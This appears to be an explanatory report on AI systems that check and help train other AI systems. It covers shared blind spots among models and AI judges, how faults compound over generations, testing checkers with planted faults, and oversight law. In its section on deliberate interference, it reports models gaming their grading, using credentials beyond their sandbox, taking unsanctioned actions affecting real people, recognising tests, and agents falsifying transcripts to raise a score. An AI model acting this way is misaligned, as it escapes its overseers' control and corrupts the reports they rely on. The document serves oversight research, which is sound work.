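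In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, whereas the correlations between pairs of models had predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%, but even 3.0% is above the prediction. A developer with three or more checks therefore needs to count the faults that all of them miss.

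### How often models make the same mistake

Most of the evidence comes from questions with known answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

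Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did models with the same architecture. Accurate models also tended to make similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information connects them. Choosing models from different companies is therefore not a reliable way to get different mistakes.

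When one model grades another, shared mistakes inflate scores because the judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether nine AI judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. They measured similarity by how much more often a model agreed with the judge than two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree with each other. The judges then marked the models' written answers without an answer key. Models more similar to a judge tended to get higher marks from it, with an average correlation of 0.84.

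Accuracy explains part of that correlation, since accurate models resemble accurate judges and also deserve better marks. After adjustment for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and remained statistically significant for every judge. In one case, a Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model answered more of the same questions correctly in multiple-choice form (51% against 41%).

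Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each one with similarly accurate models from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. This is troubling because developers are likely to rely more on AI checks as models improve and people find it harder to spot the models' mistakes.

### Nine judges, about two votes

A developer might hope that a large panel of judges would cancel out individual errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

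*9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18*

With a correlation of 0.391 between judges, even an unlimited number of them would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone.

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the pairs, but 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. If the judges had erred independently, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike, so their nine votes were then only as informative as 1.94 independent votes.

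Some questions are hard for everyone, so even models that aren't alike could make errors on the same ones. Kohli estimated each pair's difficulty from how much 100 people disagreed about it. Difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voters would have achieved, or 13.5% with a finer measure. An answer counted as correct if most of the 100 people chose it, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable disagreements. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

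Models can also make the same mistakes on specialist questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but correct answers were often outvoted.

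A model's confidence may not reveal these shared errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model and Claude models were highly confident in some of the wrong answers they shared. This is weak evidence by itself, because the sample was only 46 science questions and the tendency to choose the same wrong answer was not statistically significant.

### Does a model from another family help?

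Using models from different families makes their errors less alike, but the benefit can be small. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims. Simple programs read each model's internal activity to decide whether to accept a claim. Choosing two models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims accepted by both fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the activity, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

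The number of errors two models share depends on each model's error rate as well as on how similar their errors are, so a pair with less similar errors can do worse if one of the models is less accurate. In Kohli's panel, each of the three pairs with the most similar errors contained models from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel to 1.93 votes.

The case for using a second model family is somewhat stronger when the task is reviewing finished work. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and scripts that Claude had written. One review by a fresh Claude session and one by another company's model found 56.7% of the errors between them, compared with 42.7% for two fresh Claude sessions.

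However, two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so that model's skill may account for much of the gain. A weaker outside model scored no better than Claude. Song also found problems in the records of some Claude reviews and excluded one set of them, which is another reason to be cautious about the size of the gain.

A model that reviews its own answers may reject many of them without improving them. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), self-review found the most errors but also rejected 35% of the correct answers. It made 6.6 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 2.3 for a reviewer from another model family. Only the outside reviewer significantly improved accuracy. As the title suggests, that improvement may be due more to the reviewer's ability than to its family.

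Models seem to have trouble correcting their own errors partly because they see the work as their own. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites an experiment in which models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when researchers presented them as someone else's. This failure rate averaged 64.5% across 14 open models. A new session might avoid this problem, but the reviewer would still have the same training.

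Reviewers from different model families can also fail together when a task is hard for all of them. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had ten models review one another's code, including many programs that rested on a false assumption. Seven reviewers, including four Claude models, accepted 77–95% of the wrong programs. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter but rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. Given a correct and a wrong version of the same program, the models accepted the correct one and rejected the wrong one in only 4–19% of cases. Combining a lenient reviewer with a strict one from another family would still not give a developer a reliable check.

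Contradictions can reveal some shared errors even without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one was true, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If two models both accept both claims, both have made an error. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and both also accept the true claim in 6 of those 10. The contradictions expose 6 shared errors. In the other 4 pairs, the models accept only the false claim, so without an answer key their answers look correct.

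### How a fault grows or fades over generations

A shared blind spot becomes more serious when each model helps build the next. Suppose 0.5% of a model's outputs contain a particular fault, and each generation multiplies that share by 1.5. After five generations, the share reaches about 3.8%. If each generation multiplies it by 0.7 instead, it falls to about 0.08%.

The factor by which a fault changes each generation depends on how strongly training spreads it and how much of it the checks miss. Suppose the fault would triple each generation if nobody removed any faulty outputs. If the checks miss half of those outputs, the factor is 3 × 0.5, or 1.5. If they miss 23%, it is about 0.7, so the fault shrinks. If they miss exactly a third, the fault stays at the same level.

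This simple model treats each generation alike, but several things could change the factor:

- **Grading can raise it.** An AI judge that slightly prefers the faulty style can turn an occasional habit into a frequent one.
- **Data selection can raise it** by giving high scores to documents that contain the fault.
- **Real data can lower it.** New human writing dilutes the fault, as long as the human writing does not contain it too.
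- **Software checks can lower it** where the fault makes a program fail or a calculation come out wrong.

Visible filtering may not remove everything that matters, because traits can also pass through data that seems unrelated to them, as in subliminal learning.

The factor can also differ between faults. Suppose the original 0.5% consists of 0.4% that the checks usually catch, with a factor of 0.7, and 0.1% that they all miss, with a factor of 1.5.

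| Generation | Faults the checks usually catch | Faults in the shared blind spot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.50% |
| 1 | 0.28% | 0.15% | 0.43% |
| 2 | 0.20% | 0.23% | 0.42% |
| 3 | 0.14% | 0.34% | 0.47% |
| 4 | 0.10% | 0.51% | 0.60% |
| 5 | 0.07% | 0.76% | 0.83% |

The faults that the checks can detect become rarer in every generation, so the developer's records show steady improvement. But the total number of faults starts to rise after the second generation, and by the fifth, more than nine-tenths are of kinds the checks tend to miss.

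There is some evidence that ordinary mistakes become less common in a single step of one model training another. Goel and colleagues trained stronger student models on labels from weaker supervisors, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. Some test questions were ones the supervisor got wrong but the student could answer after training on correct labels. Students trained on the supervisor's labels still got 71.9% of these questions right.

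The students also gained more from this training when their mistakes differed from the supervisor's, so a successor that closely resembles its predecessor may benefit less. The experiment covered one step of training on fixed tasks, and the students did not go on to choose data, grade answers or write tests for another model. The subliminal-learning experiment used a chain of ten students, but each learned only from lists of numbers. No one appears to have published a measurement of the factor over a full development cycle, so a developer can't yet assume that it is above or below one.

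### When a model interferes deliberately

All the faults above can arise unintentionally. A model might also interfere with a check deliberately, for example because it has learned to pursue a high score or a goal its developers did not intend. If several checks used copies of that model, the copies could share the goal as well as the blind spots.

Shared blind spots and deliberate interference call for different evidence. People can measure a shared blind spot by planting faults and counting how many the checks miss, and measuring it does not change it. A model that interferes deliberately, however, might stop when it suspects a test.

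Several recent results suggest that the most advanced models rarely interfere in this way. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google's model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, though in rare cases it did try to game its grading during training. Google's longer report on the model finds that AI is automating some parts of AI research but that people remain involved, so they could still notice a problem.

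*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports that Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior from the model as low. In a deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

"Low" is still a more cautious rating than Anthropic gave in April, when it described the overall alignment risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models." By September, Anthropic had raised the rating to low for Mythos 5.1 because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. In one of these evaluations, run by AISI, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the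 UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. The incident made the model's behavior in high-stakes settings harder to predict, although it was not an attack on Anthropic's own monitoring.

A clean result may not be conclusive, for several reasons. The models often recognize when they are being tested. Anthropic's August report also lists the possibilities that models have stronger covert abilities than the company believes, that these abilities change suddenly as models grow, and that some misalignment appears only in contexts that tests do not reach.

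Tests can also miss rare misbehavior. Even if clean results rule out a misbehavior rate above 1%, a model that takes a million actions inside a company could still misbehave up to 10,000 times. If related models score the tests, some of the clean results may be failures that the scorers missed.

Some of the OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face attack falsified small parts of their transcripts, so there is already one clear case of AI agents interfering with their own records. But they were trying to influence a test score, and nothing METR found suggests that they planned to sabotage their successors. Current evidence therefore gives no reason to think that hidden sabotage is widespread, but it is too weak to justify relying on one family of models for every check. Even if no model ever interfered deliberately, shared blind spots would be reason enough to avoid relying on a single family.

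### People share errors too

Human checks also have weaknesses. Two engineers who learned the same method may overlook the same bug, and a person who has just approved fifty good code changes may read the next one less carefully. An AI reviewer can give the last change as much computation as the first. If people spent the same total time reviewing code after Anthropic's output rose eightfold, each line would get an eighth as much attention.

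In a rough comparison from Kohli's data, ten people judging the same sentences were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset, while the nine AI judges were worth 2.2 to 2.5. The people's judgments were also far from independent, though less alike than the models'. The comparison favors people somewhat because their majority answer defined the right answer, so a mistake most of them shared would count as correct.

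The best argument for AI review is that it can find what people miss. Anthropic found that Claude would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. The company's engineers had missed all of these bugs, so Claude must miss somewhat different things than they do.

But this result does not show how well Claude would do alone. Suppose a set of changes contains 300 bugs and people catch 270. Claude catches 10 of the 30 they miss, so 20 get past both. The table shows what would happen if Claude worked alone, depending on how many of the 270 it also caught.

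| Share of the 270 bugs that Claude also catches | Missed by people alone | Missed by Claude alone | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 47 | 20 |
| 60% | 30 | 128 | 20 |

Anthropic's study covered only bugs that people had missed, so it can't show which row is closer to the truth. In both rows, adding Claude to human review prevents a third of the remaining bugs, but replacing people with Claude lets more bugs through.

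The benefit may also shrink as Claude writes more of the code. Anthropic says its engineers wrote the code behind those past incidents, so Claude was mostly looking for other people's mistakes. Claude now writes most of the code it reviews, so it is more likely than human reviewers to share the author's blind spots. Anthropic would need to repeat the study on incidents caused by Claude's code to learn whether Claude still catches a third of the bugs that people miss.

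## Handing over a step while keeping a working check

A developer can let AI do most of a step and still know how often it makes mistakes, as long as people keep some evidence that came from a source other than the AI. Much of that evidence has to exist before training begins.

### How much to hand over

Before handing over a step, a developer should know how people would discover the AI's mistakes, and whether they would do so before the successor depends on the work. The table applies this test to each step.

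| Step | What an AI can take over now | What checks it | What people should keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Running filters, writing examples, proposing a new filter | People label a random sample by topic and dialect. Small models train on the chosen data and on a random selection. | Fixing the final mixture |
| Training | Writing code, restarting crashed runs, scoring answers | People review every change to the scoring and compare the AI's verdicts with their own. | Changing what earns a reward, starting a full-size run |
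| Testing | Running tests, drafting questions, marking answers | People attempt a sample of the questions. An older model takes the same test. | Accepting the result |
| Search for failures | Trying attacks, suggesting where to look, sorting the results | People plant faults, bring in a second searcher and read a random sample of transcripts. | Ending the search |
| Use or release | Compiling the evidence, writing a first draft | A person lists every planned test in advance and writes a conclusion from the raw results before reading the draft. | Approving the model |

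Scoring and marking belong in the second column only if people have tested the AI judge on the same kind of work. An AI judge that agrees with doctors about medical advice may still be poor at marking legal advice.

The decisions in the last column are hard to hand over because there are so few of them. Suppose an AI made ten release decisions and all ten turned out well. Its error rate could still be as high as 26%, since an AI that is wrong that often has about a 5% chance of getting ten in a row right. By contrast, an AI that labels documents makes thousands of judgments a day, so people can measure its error rate within a week.

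An examiner can go through the same table with a developer and ask who does each piece of work, when someone last measured the error rate, and what the rate was.

### What to prepare before training

The most widely useful preparation is a reference set, a collection of examples that people have labeled without seeing an AI's answer. Developers can use it to test a data filter, a judge used in training or a grader of test transcripts. If two people label the same 500 examples and each spends five minutes per example, the labeling takes about 83 hours in total, plus the time a third person needs to settle disagreements. If an AI judge then agrees with the labels 90% of the time, the margin of error on that figure is about 2.6 percentage points.

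The two people's disagreements are worth recording because if they label a fifth of the examples differently, a judge that agrees with either of them 80% of the time may be doing as well as a person could. The set also has to stay out of the training data and out of reach of the agents working on the pipeline, and people have to replace part of it regularly as the work changes.

Developers should also settle the main tests before training begins, and store the questions, the scoring program, the time limits, the number of attempts and the passing score. They can then compute a cryptographic hash of these files, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character, and give it to someone outside the team. That person can later recompute the hash from the files, which takes seconds, to confirm that nobody changed the test to suit the model.

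Fixed tests get easier as models improve, and they can't cover an ability that nobody expected. The developer therefore also has to write new tests and report their results separately. If the scoring program has a bug, people can still repair it, as long as they report the scores from before and after the repair.

### Checks while the AI works

The developer should record which model wrote or chose each piece of training data, what instructions the model was given, and what source the data came from. At 200 bytes per document, records for 10 billion documents take up about 2 terabytes, which is very little for a company that trains large models. Getting every team to keep the records in the same form is harder. Without the records, a developer who finds a fault in one model may have to discard far more data than necessary, or leave the fault in.

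A judge model from another developer can catch some errors that a company's own models share, even if it scores only a sample. Suppose the company's model has scored 100,000 transcripts and the outside model rescores a random 5,000 of them. If the two disagree on 8%, people have 400 disagreements to settle.

People should also read some of the 4,600 verdicts on which the judges agree, because any errors the two models share will be among them. If a random 100 of these contain 4 mistakes, the full 4,600 probably contain about 180, though a sample that small gives only a rough estimate. Reading all 500 transcripts at five minutes each takes about 42 hours.

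The larger drawback of an outside judge may be the loss of confidentiality, since the transcripts can reveal how a company trains its models. A developer can avoid sending them to a competitor by running an open-weight model on its own computers. The measurements of shared errors suggest that a weak judge from another family may add little, so the developer should test it on the reference set first.

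None of these checks measures how often finished work is wrong in ways that no AI judge notices, so people have to redo a random sample of tasks from the beginning without seeing what the AI did. If they redo 60 tasks and find no errors in the AI's versions, they can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 tasks, also without errors. If each task takes four hours, the smaller sample takes 240 hours and the larger one 1,200.

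It makes sense to check some kinds of work more often than others. A change to the score used in training is worth checking every time, however short it is, while routine plotting code may need only an occasional look.

Current practice can fall far short of this. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German summary of AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), reports that about 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor flagged about 100,000 of their logs, and people read about 50 of those. Even if those 50 were a random sample and all proved harmless, as many as 5,800 of the flagged logs (5.8%) could still be real violations. If an AI chose the 50 logs, people could infer even less about the rest.

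### Keeping something to go back to

When a check finds a serious fault, the developer needs an earlier version to return to. Training programs can save a copy of the model at regular intervals. A copy of a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, or several times that if it includes everything needed to resume training.

The main drawback of going back is the wasted computing power. Suppose faulty data enters 40% of the way through a training run and people discover it at 90%. If they have a copy of the model from just before the data entered, they lose half of a run's computing power. Without one, they have to start again and lose 90%.

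The developer should also keep an older, better-understood model ready to take over the newer one's work on the pipeline. If the model that grades the successor's answers turns out to be faulty, the team can then switch to the older model instead of continuing with the faulty one for lack of an alternative. A practice switch would show whether the older model still runs with the current software.

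### Measuring a checker with planted faults

All of this assumes that people know how well each check works. They can find out by planting known faults and counting how many the checker finds. For an AI that reviews code, the procedure might be:

1. People collect 50 faults, preferably real ones from past incidents, and write down what each one is. A model from the same family as the checker should not choose them, because it may leave out the kinds they both overlook.
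2. They put the faults into copies of ordinary code changes and mix these with changes they believe to be sound. A checker that flagged everything would find all 50 faults, so they also need to count false alarms.
3. The checker reviews the changes with the same instructions, information and time limits that it has in normal use.
4. People compare its reports with their list, and count a fault as found only if the report identifies it.
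5. They delete the copies, so that no planted fault reaches the real code or the successor's training data.

Suppose the checker finds 46 of the 50, or 92%. The 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 81% to 98%. A checker with a true rate of 81% would find 46 or more only about 2.5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 98% would find 46 or fewer about as rarely.

That range makes a large practical difference. If the real work contains 1,000 faults of the same kinds, the best estimate is that 80 will get past the checker, but the number could be anywhere from about 20 to 190. Planting more faults narrows the range:

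| Faults planted | Faults found | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46 | 81–98% |
| 200 | 184 | 87–95% |
| 500 | 460 | 89–94% |

A checker can also have a good average but be weak on one kind of fault. If the 50 faults were ten each of five kinds, and all four misses were of one kind, the checker found only six of those ten. With only ten faults to measure from, its true detection rate for that kind could be anywhere from 26% to 88%.

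The result doesn't measure how well the checker finds kinds of fault that nobody planted. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 real faults are of unfamiliar kinds and the checker finds only 30% of those. It would miss 140 of them and 64 of the others, a total of 204 instead of the expected 80. Planting 500 familiar faults would not reveal this. People may find some unfamiliar kinds when they redo the random tasks, and the developer can plant those in the next round.

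AISI measured something similar when it used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to check another model's behavior. According to ai-monitor, Astra missed 19% of the known violations, and 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning. Perhaps the reasoning made the violations sound justified. A developer who tested Astra without the reasoning and then deployed it with the reasoning would get far more misses than it expected, which is a reason to measure a checker again after giving it more information.

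A checker may also work harder when it suspects a test. Astra recognized that it was being tested in 85% of AISI's runs, although the testers had tried to disguise the tests. So planted faults should look like ordinary work and be mixed in with it. When several checks examine the same work, the developer should also record which planted faults every check missed.

### Stopping rules

A low score helps only if it changes what the developer does, and people under pressure to finish a model may find reasons to dismiss it. So the developer should write down in advance which result will stop the handover, who will act on it and what will happen next. For the code reviewer, the rule might be that people take over its reviews if it misses too many faults in a monthly test of 50.

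The table compares two versions of that rule for a checker that normally finds 92% of planted faults.

| People take over if it misses | False alarm at the normal 92% | Chance of noticing a drop to 85% | Chance of noticing a drop to 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 10% | 64% | 98% |
| 9 or more | 2% | 33% | 91% |

The stricter rule would interrupt the work unnecessarily about once a year. The looser one would do so about once every five years, but it would take three months on average to detect a drop to 85%. If generations are only 90 days apart, a successor could by then depend on the poorly checked work. A developer can limit the disruption from false alarms by planting another 50 faults as soon as the rule is triggered, and returning the work to the AI if the new result is good.

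The same approach works for other measurements. A developer might stop using a data filter if its decisions drift too far from people's labels, or suspend a training run if part of its data has no record of where it came from. Only someone who isn't responsible for the release date should be able to grant an exception.

### What outside bodies recommend

A developer can run all of these checks and still choose which results to publish, so outsiders want some access of their own. They may also learn things the company has missed. According to ai-monitor, OpenAI discovered the July attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face reported the break-in.

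GovAI recommends placing auditors inside the leading companies. It also wants companies to report how far they have automated their research, how fast their models are improving, how they divide their research spending and how they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic are among the paper's many authors, so these ideas have some support inside the companies that would have to comply.

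A report on high-stakes decisions would be most useful if it described particular cases, because an examiner would learn almost nothing from a statement that "humans remain in the loop". For a decision to start a full-size training run, the report could list which model proposed the run, which evidence an AI had summarized, and what the person who approved the run had read in full.

CSET suggests several indicators that an auditor could track over time. One is how much computing power goes to AI-designed experiments compared with human-designed ones, which would give some idea of how far managers trust AI to choose research. Another is the share of improvements for which an AI would deserve to be first author. CSET also suggests recording how often people review or step in, and how long a company uses its best model internally before releasing it.

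Beyond reporting, GovAI recommends concrete safety requirements for continued development, secure and isolated environments for AI research, and close monitoring of high-stakes experiments, with a way to shut them down. The shutdown mechanism resembles a developer's own stopping rule, except that the government could use it too.

AISI prefers to begin with voluntary practice. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes working with companies on practices that could later inform formal standards, and says it does not seek to impose requirements. It also says that AI progress has outpaced several ways of managing risk, especially now that risks emerge during development. AISI's technical primer explains that development matters so much because each generation shapes the next more strongly as AI does a larger share of the work.

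There are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring. To address this, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American nonprofit, has started the *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* with an initial grant of $875,000. The project aims to set thresholds that people can act on and to work out who should respond when a system crosses one. IST also plans to work with developers, evaluators and government safety bodies to write guidance on managing the risks.

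Voluntary arrangements depend on companies' continued cooperation. AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the UK has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. It listed ten gaps, including weak controls on internal use and training, no independent verification of companies' safety claims and no power to halt a deployment. However, new British powers would have limited reach because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models.

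### What the law requires now

California's law is the most specific about internal use. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from using their own models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of internal-use risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report about it. The law also protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks.

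SB 53 leaves several gaps for an examiner. The public can read the framework but not the summaries of internal-use risk. A risk counts as "catastrophic" only if an incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so a biased grader or a badly repaired test would not normally qualify. If generations are 90 days apart, a fault could arise in one model and reach its successor between two quarterly summaries.

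New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents, and it creates a state office to oversee developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply, and companies that sign it agree to give the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks by the time the model reaches the European market. These duties center on models that reach the market, and CSET warns that the Act may not cover internal use outside the EU. An American company could therefore spend months using a model to build its successor before European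 regulators received a report on the model.

CSET concluded in January that California's law and the European code do little to show how far companies have automated AI research. Neither requires a company to publish a reviewer's error rate, a record of which model wrote its training data or a list of decisions that AI influenced. A developer can comply with both without doing most of the checks described above.

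### What the bills in Congress would add

Members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals by December 4, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | What sets it apart | What it could mean for AI-built AI |
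|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Evaluators could find problems, but companies would have no fixed federal standard to meet |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model | Approval could come after the model has already helped to build its successor |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Places government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for some unintended actions by their models and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow | Evaluators could see internal use as it happens |

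The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what GovAI recommends, since it includes evaluators inside companies and a possible speed limit. But most of its measures wouldn't start for 18 months, long enough for a company to build six generations at 90 days each.

### Cost, secrecy and competitors

Running these checks on all five steps of the pipeline might take about ten people, or 2% of a research staff of 500. This estimate assumes that for each step, people spend 83 hours a quarter on a reference set, 50 hours a month planting faults and 240 hours a month redoing tasks. That comes to about 318 hours a month per step, or two full-time employees.

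The work of checking does not have to grow with the AI's output. ai-monitor reports that the average OpenAI researcher now directs nearly six days of agent work for each day of their own, compared with half a day at the start of the year. People could never redo all of that work, but a random sample of 60 tasks gives the same confidence about the error rate whether it comes from 1,000 tasks or 12,000. But a 1% error rate means 10 faulty tasks in 1,000 and 120 in 12,000, so a developer that wants to limit the number of faults has to require a lower error rate as output grows, and showing that the AI meets it takes a larger sample.

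Secrecy is a harder objection to answer, because some evidence about AI research could help competitors. Anthropic gave this reason for redacting METR's assessment of the company's progress. But *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes that Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public. It therefore had a financial interest in how investors saw that progress.

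CSET suggests that companies give detailed reports to the government and more general ones to the public. It also warns that strict legal duties to disclose could make companies more careful about what they now share informally, because their lawyers would have more say. But much of the evidence about checks isn't very sensitive. A company can publish that its code reviewer found 46 of 50 planted faults, and say what kinds of faults they were, without revealing how it trains its models.

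A careful company may also fall behind competitors that skip the checks. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, uses game theory to study the related choice of whether to start recursive self-improvement when another party faces the same decision. Conitzer also argues that nobody yet has a clear framework for predicting the outcome.

Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to keep their checks. Each gains 3 points if both keep them and 2 if both skip them. If only one skips them, it gains 4 and the other gains 1. Each company then does better by skipping the checks, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 points instead of 3.

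Suppose skipping the checks also causes accidents, and the company responsible loses 2 points on average. A company that skips alone now gets 2 points instead of 4, and if both skip, each gets nothing. Each company then does better by keeping its checks, even if the other doesn't. The objection about competitors is therefore strongest when other people bear most of the damage. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' actions, so the company that took the risk would pay for more of the damage. The Act would not bind companies in other countries, so GovAI also recommends international agreements and ways to verify them.

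### Where ordinary tool use ends

Any rule about AI that builds AI also has to leave room for ordinary tools. Engineers have used automatic code completion for years, and requiring an audit of every suggestion would be unworkable. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay for IST, Jackson asks how to tell routine development from true recursive self-improvement and which arrangements need stronger safeguards.

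One answer is to use several levels. *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), a commentary that the Chinese site Huxiu republished in July, proposes five:

1. Ordinary research assistance needs no extra limits.
2. Automatic optimization toward a fixed goal has to run in isolation and keep logs.
3. Systems that form their own hypotheses or change a model's structure get restricted resources and compulsory outside testing.
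4. Systems that do most of the research need a special license and continuous audits.
5. Full recursive self-improvement may not take place without supervision, and every experiment needs an international assessment.

The commentary would also divide up evaluation so that no single system could complete the whole loop. Its levels depend mainly on how independently an AI works, but even a very limited tool can do serious harm. A code-completion program belongs to the first level, but if it suggests one wrong line in the code that computes the training score, that line could change how the successor behaves.

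Another approach is to set the line by ability. The essay that criticizes OpenAI's red line for self-improvement tentatively proposes setting it at a task that would take a good researcher about two months without AI, such as writing a paper that a leading AI conference accepts. This is more concrete than "superhuman", but an AI could begin grading its successors long before the company crossed the line. An examiner who measures an AI's ability also learns little about what the company lets it do.

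It is more practical to decide which work needs a check by looking at what the work can affect than by looking at how capable the AI is. The developer needs a measured check if an AI's output could change what the successor learns, how it is scored or who may use it, and no person will examine that change closely. This applies even if the AI is only completing a line of code. A far more capable AI that drafts an internal newsletter may need no check.
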